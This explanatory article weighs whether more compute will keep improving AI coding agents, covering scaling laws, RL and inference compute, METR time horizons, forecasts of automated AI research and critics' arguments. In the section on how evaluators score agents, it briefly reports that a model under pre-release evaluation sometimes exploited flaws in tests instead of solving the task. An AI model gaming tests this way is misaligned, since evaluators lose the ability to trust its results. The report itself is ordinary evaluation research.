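# Whether Scaling Compute Will Keep Improving AI Coding and Agentic Performance

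## What scaling compute means and how agents are measured

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an artificial intelligence (AI) model, and scaling compute means using more of it. Developers measure compute in arithmetic operations, chip-hours, tokens or money. Since 2020, the leading companies have increased it many times over, and their language models have gone from continuing a passage of text to writing software and carrying out tasks that take a skilled person hours. A model that takes many steps and uses tools such as a command line to carry out a task is called an agent.

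Researchers disagree about whether more compute will keep making agents better at coding and other long tasks. Some point to trends that have held for years. Others respond that steady gains have required exponentially growing inputs, which no company can supply forever. Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure progress, since a score can rise every year while the gain from each unit of compute falls.

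### Where the compute goes

In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one) in a very large body of text and code. The compute required depends on how much text the model reads and how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, it has. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts it at about six operations per parameter for every training token, so training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ operations.

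Reinforcement-learning (RL) training follows. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters according to whether the attempts succeed. Both steps use compute. The method needs a way to check answers, and code suits it well because a program either passes its tests or fails them. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on the costs of scaling, points out that RL training improves only abilities whose results a computer can verify and that companies care enough about to train.

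Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the compute a trained model uses to work on a task. A user can increase it by letting the model reason longer, take more steps or make several attempts. The developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all later use, but each task needs new inference compute. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord compares extra training to giving an employee more years of education, and extra inference to giving them more time for each job.

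Pre-training, RL training and inference compete for the same chips, and the balance between them has shifted twice since 2020.

### How the emphasis moved

The early case for spending on pre-training rested on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, training data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss, which falls as a model predicts text better. With size and data well chosen, loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, and the relation held across eight orders of magnitude. The curve was smooth enough to use for planning, but very shallow. Doubling the compute cut the loss by about 3%, and halving the loss took twenty doublings, or about a million times the compute.

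Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most new compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer should use 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the training tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. The earlier group had used one fixed training schedule for every run, which skewed its comparison. To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, on the compute budget of an older model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. Their formula,

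L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

gives the loss L for N parameters and D training tokens. The last two terms shrink as the model and its data grow, but E, the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of text itself, does not, so diminishing returns are part of the formula.

The Chinchilla rule of thumb, about 20 training tokens per parameter, minimises loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes developers who train small models far past that ratio because they are cheaper to run. Loss is also an imperfect guide to ability. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that average loss can follow a smooth curve as models grow, while performance on particular tasks may improve, level off or get worse.

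For several years, adding compute produced visibly better models. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, according to Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025). In September 2024, OpenAI presented its first reasoning model, o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 improved with more RL training and with more time to think. On a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, the older GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one answer per problem, 83% when 64 answers went to a vote, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000.

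Growth in pre-training compute meanwhile stalled for a time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that GPT-4.5, a very large pre-trained model that OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed many observers, and that GPT-5, released that summer, used less pre-training compute, according to an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI. One reason was the limited supply of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a pre-training run of 10²⁷ operations, the size the older trend called for, would have occupied around half of OpenAI's processors for three months. The other reason was that RL training for a while produced similar gains for a small fraction of the money.

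Agents then pushed inference compute up again. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the token limits that evaluators typically set. The limit is about 64,000 tokens for a question in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and up to about 16 million, or 250 times as many, for a software task in SWE-Bench Pro. In the 2026 exchange, Ord expected companies to keep spending on pre-training, RL training and inference, and suggested a split of perhaps 3:1:2, with the share of pre-training falling as high-quality text runs out.

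### How a coding agent works, and how evaluators score it

A coding agent consists of a model and a harness (sometimes called a scaffold), the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The harness that McFadyen and colleagues used is typical. It gives the model a description of the task, and the model writes some reasoning and then a command, such as one to list a project's files or run a Python script. The harness runs the command in an isolated environment and adds the output to the text the model reads before choosing its next command. When this text passes 130,000 tokens, the model writes a summary that replaces the older part. In this study, the agent could submit its work more than once. An attempt ended when the agent used up its token budget, which limited the total tokens the model could read and write in that attempt, or when it kept submitting much the same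 answer. In runs where the agent received feedback on whether its answer was correct, the attempt also ended at the first correct submission.

A program then checks the result, usually by running tests. Because the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, evaluators run each task several times and report the share of attempts that pass, called the success rate. This rate depends on the harness and budget as well as the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports an extreme case in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments, with the benchmark's neutral harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own adaptations. The tests themselves can also be flawed. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the tests instead of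 solving the task, and the result depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

Success rates on different benchmarks are hard to compare, since 50% on an easy test may show less ability than 20% on a hard one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed a common scale called the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. One task provides example files and asks for a Python script that converts data from one format to another, which requires inferring the conversion rules. Skilled people took 56 minutes. The 170 tasks ranged from one-second choices to projects of many hours, and each agent attempted each task about eight times.

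Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, p is one half. The time horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter than the one at 50%, and a ratio of five gives a β of about 0.86. With that β, an agent with a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, as OpenAI's o3 had in 2025, should complete the 56-minute task about 64% of the time. It should reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 22 minutes.

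A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about two hours. It doesn't measure how long the agent can keep working, and the agent may finish the tasks much sooner. METR (2026) put the error in these estimates at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. Horizons also differ by domain, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the agent had to operate a computer by sight.

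The doubling time is the calendar time it takes for the best time horizon to double. Kwa and colleagues estimated it at 207 days over 2019 to 2025. They trusted this slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together. A figure of about four months has since become common, and appears in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

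Every such test eventually saturates, meaning that the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. When OpenAI presented o1, it said that recent models had saturated two mathematics benchmarks. The time-horizon suite also saturated once agents could do most of its longest tasks, and METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended ones.

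### Progress per year, per tenfold and per dollar

People who ask whether scaling still works may be asking whether performance still rises each year, whether it still rises with each tenfold increase in compute, or whether a dollar buys more performance than it used to. The answers can differ for the same models at the same time.

Suppose that an agent's score on some benchmark rises 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Returns of this kind are logarithmic: multiplying the compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points. If compute grows by a factor g each year, the yearly gain is 10 × log₁₀(g) points. Fivefold growth gives 10 × 0.70, or about 7 points a year. Starting from an arbitrary score of 40, three years look like this:

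| Year | Compute (start = 1) | Score | Extra compute per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 | – |
| 1 | 5 | 47 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 25 | 54 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 125 | 61 | 14.3 |

The score column shows steady progress, but the last column shows that the compute needed for each additional point rises fivefold every year. If compute then grows only 1.5-fold a year, the annual gain drops to about 1.8 points and the next 7 points take roughly four years, even though each tenfold increase in compute still adds 10 points. A yearly trend can therefore bend merely because compute growth has slowed, and it can stay straight for years while returns on compute are poor.

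Yearly gains also combine the effects of more compute and better methods, like those that let Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same training compute. *The Scaling Paradox* cites estimates by Epoch AI that training compute was growing about fourfold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together these are equivalent to a twelvefold increase in compute. In the worked example, that would add 10.8 points a year, 6 from compute and 4.8 from algorithms. Crediting the whole gain to compute would overstate its return by nearly 80%.

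The cost of matching last year's score can fall while the cost of beating this year's best rises. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its November 2026 model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. This is the company's own measurement, but the price of a fixed level of performance does usually fall. Reaching a new level first can cost far more. Ord estimates that in late 2024, OpenAI's o3 in its most expensive setting cost about $3,000 per task on the benchmark ARC-AGI, for puzzles that an untrained person would solve for $3.

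The return on a tenfold increase in compute depends on the measures used. A doubling time of 207 days makes the time horizon grow about 3.4-fold a year. That is nearly in proportion to training compute, which grows fourfold a year, and roughly the square root of the twelvefold growth that includes algorithmic improvements. This rough arithmetic leaves out growth in inference compute, but it shows why a critic who looks at loss and an optimist who looks at time horizons can reach opposite conclusions about the same models. A one-point gain in score has no fixed economic value either, and Ord allows in *The Scaling Paradox* that financial returns may grow much faster than the technical measures.

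### Why a logarithmic axis flatters the trend

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts, one for training compute and one for test-time compute, and accuracy climbed steadily in both. The compute axes were logarithmic, so each equal step multiplied the compute by the same factor. The scores in the table above form a straight line on such an axis, but on an ordinary axis they rise steeply and then flatten, because the first 7 points take 4 units of compute and the last 7 take 100. A logarithmic axis is a reasonable choice for quantities that range over many orders of magnitude, but it can make the return on compute look constant. OpenAI's charts had no numbers on the compute axis, so readers could not calculate the return.

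The published results for o1 give a rough estimate of how much extra inference compute helps. Accuracy rose from 74% with one answer per problem to 93% with 1,000, or about 6 points for each tenfold increase in attempts, but the method of choosing among the answers also changed.

A straight line on a logarithmic axis does not show that a model uses its compute cleverly. In his essay on these charts, Ord cites researchers who ran language models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. Their results also looked straight between about 20% and 80% success, then flattened near 100%. Stronger evidence of progress would be a curve that climbs more steeply than the older model's or levels off at a higher score, with both models tested over the same range of compute. If the curve has only shifted to the left, the compute needed for the same results has fallen by a constant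 factor. For this reason, McFadyen and colleagues compare model generations at matched budgets. They report the rate of improvement at the edge of the tested range in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and describe a rate below one point as diminishing returns.

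## The case that more compute will keep bringing gains

Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, and analysts who think pre-training runs will grow again expect further gains. They point out that agents have improved steadily for years while compute has grown. They expect coding to keep improving because computers can check code, which gives RL training a reliable signal. New data centres will supply the compute for bigger runs. AI also does part of the work of building new models, so each generation should help developers produce the next one sooner.

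Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the reasoning behind this view in the company's November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In his account, a developer builds a large computer, uses it to pre-train a model on a very large dataset, and then draws out the model's abilities with prompts, fine-tuning or RL training. He says those abilities come mostly from pre-training and grow as the model gets better at predicting the next token. He grants that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, but he still thinks progress in pre-training "is likely to stay informative" while other measures of ability go out of date.

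Both companies have a commercial interest in such claims. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on 5 November 2026 that it had invited outside evaluators "in anticipation of progress continuing to accelerate" (ETV Bharat, 2026). But some of the people making these claims would prefer slower progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to the same ETV Bharat article, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Pachocki expressed the same hope that month, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

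### Two records of rising performance

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126, o1 (December 2024) about 143 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) 154. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, reached 166. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 167.

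Epoch AI also found that the best score on the index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and RL training. It calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This gap is some evidence that RL training works. However, reasoning models also use more compute on each question, so the gap does not measure the effect of training alone.

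The newest readings show no slowdown. OpenAI's progress since August 2025 has been 16.4 points a year on its own version of the index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 now lead the index, although Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

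METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate was about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, it was at least 16 hours. This is a rise of about 240-fold in about three years, or roughly one doubling every four and a half months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable because the suite has too few tasks that long.

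### How fast the time horizon doubles

Published doubling times for the time horizon range from about three months to more than six. They differ mainly because growth sped up around 2024, so the result depends on where the fit begins. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. On the new suite, the doubling time was about 196 days across all models since 2019 and 89 days for models released since 2024.

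The figure of about four months lies between them. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project lowered their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland). They cited METR's new suite, the results of newer models and their further analysis of the older data. Both estimates are the forecasters' judgements of the present pace rather than the slope of a single fitted line.

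Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and carries each estimate forward for one year.

| Doubling time | Data behind it | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | All models since 2019 | 3.6-fold | 58 hours |
| 4 to 4.5 months | Forecasters' judgement, April 2026 | 6- to 8-fold | 102 to 128 hours |
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | 17-fold | 275 hours |

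The last column ranges from about a week and a half to nearly seven weeks, at 40 working hours per week. The 89-day figure is based on the fewest models. It also predates March 2026, when METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake and cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The correction has little effect on the trend, because a 20% cut at the end of a two-year series removes about a third of one doubling out of eight, which would lengthen the doubling time by only about four days.

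The ECI provides a rough check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. The check is not independent, since the rule comes from models that METR had already measured. Naam argues that such conversions greatly overstate what agents can do in real work.

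METR fits an exponential curve to its data because straight lines and hyperbolas fitted the models of 2019 to early 2025 less well. It rejects a logistic curve, which rises exponentially and then levels off, because METR has seen no sign of slowing. But the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, and METR notes that small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings. The data therefore can't rule out a slowdown that is about to begin.

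### Why the trend might continue

One early prediction based on how easy code is to check was too optimistic. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in August 2025 that there had been reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress that year, especially on programming tasks that are easy to check. Greatly expanded RL training and successful large runs might have produced an eight-hour horizon by then. METR's estimate for GPT-5, released that month, was a little over two hours on the older suite. Greenblatt concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. Opus 4.6 still passed the eight-hour mark within about six months, reaching 12 hours.

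Compute supply has grown fast enough to make larger runs possible. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, or about fivefold a year, although it expects some of the forces behind that growth to fade. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer in 2025 that releasing a model with a hundred times the compute every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold a year, which he called unrealistic. A release every three years would require about fivefold growth, which he thought might be feasible. He did not expect a pre-training run of 10²⁷ operations before 2027. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pre-training "isn't dead" and was only waiting for reasoning to run into the same slow returns.

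OpenAI's data support the idea that pre-training has picked up again. Along with his essay, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on text they had not seen in training. This measure is equivalent to the loss in scaling laws. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's latest models below 0.8. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

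*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A drop as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the older pace and about six months at the newer one. Raschka (2026) reads the data as support for the title of his article, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. However, the data cover only one company, and the test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of text. The fast period is also less than a year long.

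The argument that AI speeds up its own development received its strongest outside support in November 2026, after METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to its internal data. Mowshowitz quotes their main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the present speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research. It saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, but was not confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

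Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up was only 1.4-fold when models from all developers were included. McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions, wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

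### Forecasts that assume continued gains

Pachocki's own forecast is for pre-training. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances could come "as soon as 2027". He also wrote that he expects new abilities to appear when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though OpenAI does not know which abilities. One OpenAI model that produced a series of new mathematical results had a log-perplexity of about 0.76. At the 2026 pace, log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

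The AI Futures Project publishes more detailed forecasts. Its model estimates how much effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms, a given milestone requires. One milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he lowered the 80% time horizon he required from three years of work to one.

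The forecast depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours in early 2026, and reaching a working year, about 2,000 hours, would take nine more doublings. That would take until mid-2028 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, until about spring 2029 if it doubles every four months, and until early 2031 if it doubles every 196 days. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon would mark an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They therefore added an estimate based on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

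After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, they predict that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's own median had been about 2030. A company with such a system would do better relying on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. The group also puts the chance of an AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

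The update turns on one number. If Anthropic progresses 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for about 80% of the increase, then AI alone has raised the pace about 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance that the effect would be so large by November. The group then estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

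| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report from using AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

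The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods draw on Anthropic's data and on METR's estimate. The group also says it published quickly and may have made modelling errors. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely and shares much of the group's concern, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he points out that past observations are noisy and that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can move the predicted date a lot.

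### What a trend over time cannot show

The weakest step in the case is the move from "performance rose while compute grew" to "more compute will raise performance". Better methods contributed to the same rise. Suppose that the ECI rises by b points for each tenfold increase in training compute and by c points for each tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. With compute growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, as Epoch AI has estimated, the observed gain of 14 points a year requires

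0.60b + 0.48c = 14.

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation. If compute produced all of the past gains, b is about 23 and c is zero. If b and c are equal, each is about 13. If compute produced none of the gains, b is zero and c is about 29. All three pairs fit the past gains exactly but give different forecasts. If compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year while algorithms kept improving, the yearly gain would be about 7 points with the first pair, 10 with the second and 14 with the third.

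The companies' own explanations do not settle how much compute contributed to their recent progress. METR was confident that the speed-up at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute, a finding that The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also highlights. But that finding concerns only the change in pace, so compute growing at its old rate may still have produced much of the underlying progress. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI, in explaining its own acceleration, attributes most of the steep fall in loss in 2026 to long-term research and investment in compute, and only part to automation. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano trace much of Anthropic's speed-up to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

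AI assistance also depends on compute, because the agents that help with research run on chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay. Even if AI is now the main cause of faster progress, part of the gain still depends on a growing supply of inference compute. Separating these causes requires comparing models trained by the same methods with different amounts of compute, as Kaplan and colleagues did for loss. A chart of the best model at each date combines their effects.

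## The case that returns to compute are running down

Few critics of scaling deny that agents have improved. They question how much compute the improvement took, what caused it and how far it will go. Toby Ord argues that each gain takes many times more compute than the last, so progress must slow when companies can no longer multiply their spending. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, think that ideas now matter more than size. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, doubt that language models of any size will become reliably capable at all kinds of tasks. A critic can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. Sutskever, for example, expects AI that can learn any job, and founded Safe Superintelligence to build it.

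### Ord on the price of each gain

In *The Scaling Paradox*, his essay for Forethought, Ord restates the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues in terms of accuracy, which he defines as one divided by the loss:

C = k × a²⁰

Here C is the compute required, a is the accuracy and k is a constant. Raising accuracy by 10% takes 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7 times the compute. Better algorithms make k smaller but don't change the exponent of 20. If k falls to a third each year, a year of algorithmic progress raises accuracy by about 5.6% at constant compute, but a further 10% gain still takes about 6.7 times the compute. Ord told the podcast of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that developers had already halved the error once by increasing compute a million-fold. A second halving would need another million-fold increase, and at the third, "probably it's game over".

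The formula may make progress look worse than it is, because it leaves out the part of the loss that no model can remove. If that part were 0.5 on OpenAI's test text, to take an illustrative figure, the fall in log-perplexity from 0.99 to 0.80 since GPT-3.5 would be a 19% cut in the total but a 39% cut in the part that models can remove. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, adds that the compute in a scaling law is an abstract count of the model's work, which omits many details of how machines carry it out. The practical burden therefore also depends on those details.

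Ord thinks companies scaled up because they could afford runs thousands of times larger than any before, and because the possible benefits were vast. But he is wary of the claim that the spending pays for itself. OpenAI published two charts showing its compute and revenue each tripling every year. In the 2026 discussion that Tremlett and Ord hosted, Ord replied that if compute were producing the revenue, revenue would have to rise in exact proportion to compute, even while companies moved from pre-training to RL training and inference. He thought it more likely that OpenAI's growing revenue determines how much compute it can afford.

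Pre-training gives a model feedback on every token it predicts, but in the simplest kind of RL training, the model may take thousands of actions before it receives a single score for the result. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), estimates that RL training gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training does. The early gains added little to total compute because RL training started as a tiny share of it, but Ord thinks that another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more RL compute. Because RL training helps mainly with tasks whose results can be checked, he also expects benchmark scores to overstate progress on other tasks.

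Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) calculates an agent's hourly cost by dividing the inference cost of a task by the time a skilled person would need to do it. Using a METR chart, Ord found that GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, about the cost of a human software engineer, on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 an hour at the limit of its abilities. Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concludes that higher spending per task produced part of METR's trend toward longer time horizons, and that agents will be able to do long tasks well before anyone can afford to use them for such work. He calls this evidence moderate because the chart covered few models and may have overstated OpenAI's prices.

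In a direct reply, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared what agents spend with what a person would cost for the same task. This ratio had not risen across successive frontier models at their 50% time horizons. When Redwood capped spending at a fraction of human cost, the horizon trend barely slowed, and even at one thirty-second of human cost the horizon doubled about every three months. The capped analysis is the better test of Ord's claim because it checks whether the trend survives without the expensive runs. But the cap rises with the length of the task. If a human engineer costs $120 an hour, a cap of one thirty-second allows about $4 for a one-hour task and $60 for a 16-hour one. Agents may therefore stay cheap compared with people while the total compute needed to run them keeps growing.

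Ord expects scaling to become about half as important to AI progress as it has been since 2020. In February 2026, he predicted a little slowing that year and appreciable slowing from 2027. RL compute could still grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training compute, and perhaps tenfold again after that, and new data centres were due to open. He warned that METR's time horizons might keep rising because of heavier inference spending, which makes his forecast hard to refute with horizons alone. He also allows that a new way of using compute may turn up whenever an old one runs out. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

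### Hooker and Sutskever on ideas and scale

Hooker's *On the Slow Death of Scaling* compares small models with much larger ones. Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion outperforms BLOOM with 176 billion. According to Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, and found the same pattern. She concludes that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. In an earlier paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker asks whether a model's risks change once its compute passes a certain point, as regulations based on such thresholds assume.

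Comparisons between small newer models and large older ones are good evidence that methods and data have improved, but weak evidence about compute. A model with 8 billion parameters uses as much training compute as one with 176 billion if it is trained on 22 times as many tokens. A newer model also benefits from whatever researchers learned after the older one was trained.

In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that AI had an age of research from roughly 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from roughly 2020 to 2025. Companies liked scaling because it was low-risk, since putting more data and compute into a known recipe gave a better model. But the supply of text for pre-training is finite, and Sutskever doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He also thinks that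 testing an idea takes modest compute. Researchers built AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep-learning boom, on two graphics processors, and he says that no experiment in the original paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64.

Patel objected that researchers adopted the transformer only as it proved itself with increasing compute, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever also granted that building the best system takes much more compute than testing an idea. His position suits his company, Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, so Safe Superintelligence can compete only if good ideas make up for its smaller budget. Evidence from 2026 suggests that ideas and scale work together, since OpenAI credited both long-term research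 and compute for the faster fall in its models' loss.

### Doubts about language models themselves

Sutskever's deeper worry is that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", meaning that they apply less of what they learn to new situations. He describes a coding model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second. He thinks current models resemble a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He and Patel expect a student who also does very well, but after only 100 hours of practice, to have the better career. Sutskever suspects that developers make the problem worse by designing RL exercises with published tests in mind, so that new models score well at release.

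LeCun has similarly noted that a person can learn to drive after about ten hours of practice. Sutskever thinks evolution may explain part of that example, since people's ancestors needed good eyesight and movement. But evolution is a poor explanation for skill in mathematics or programming, which are too recent, so he concludes that people may have a better way of learning. LeCun's broader objection to the present approach, reported by the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026, is that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

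In an older post, Marcus warned that the world might not have enough compute to complete the scaling programme. He cited a manuscript, to which he was contributing, about BIG-Bench, then a leading collection of tests for language models. The manuscript estimated that mastering BIG-Bench by scaling would take just over a quarter of the electricity the United States used in 2022. He added that some important tasks, such as understanding what a speaker implies without saying it, might not improve with scale at all.

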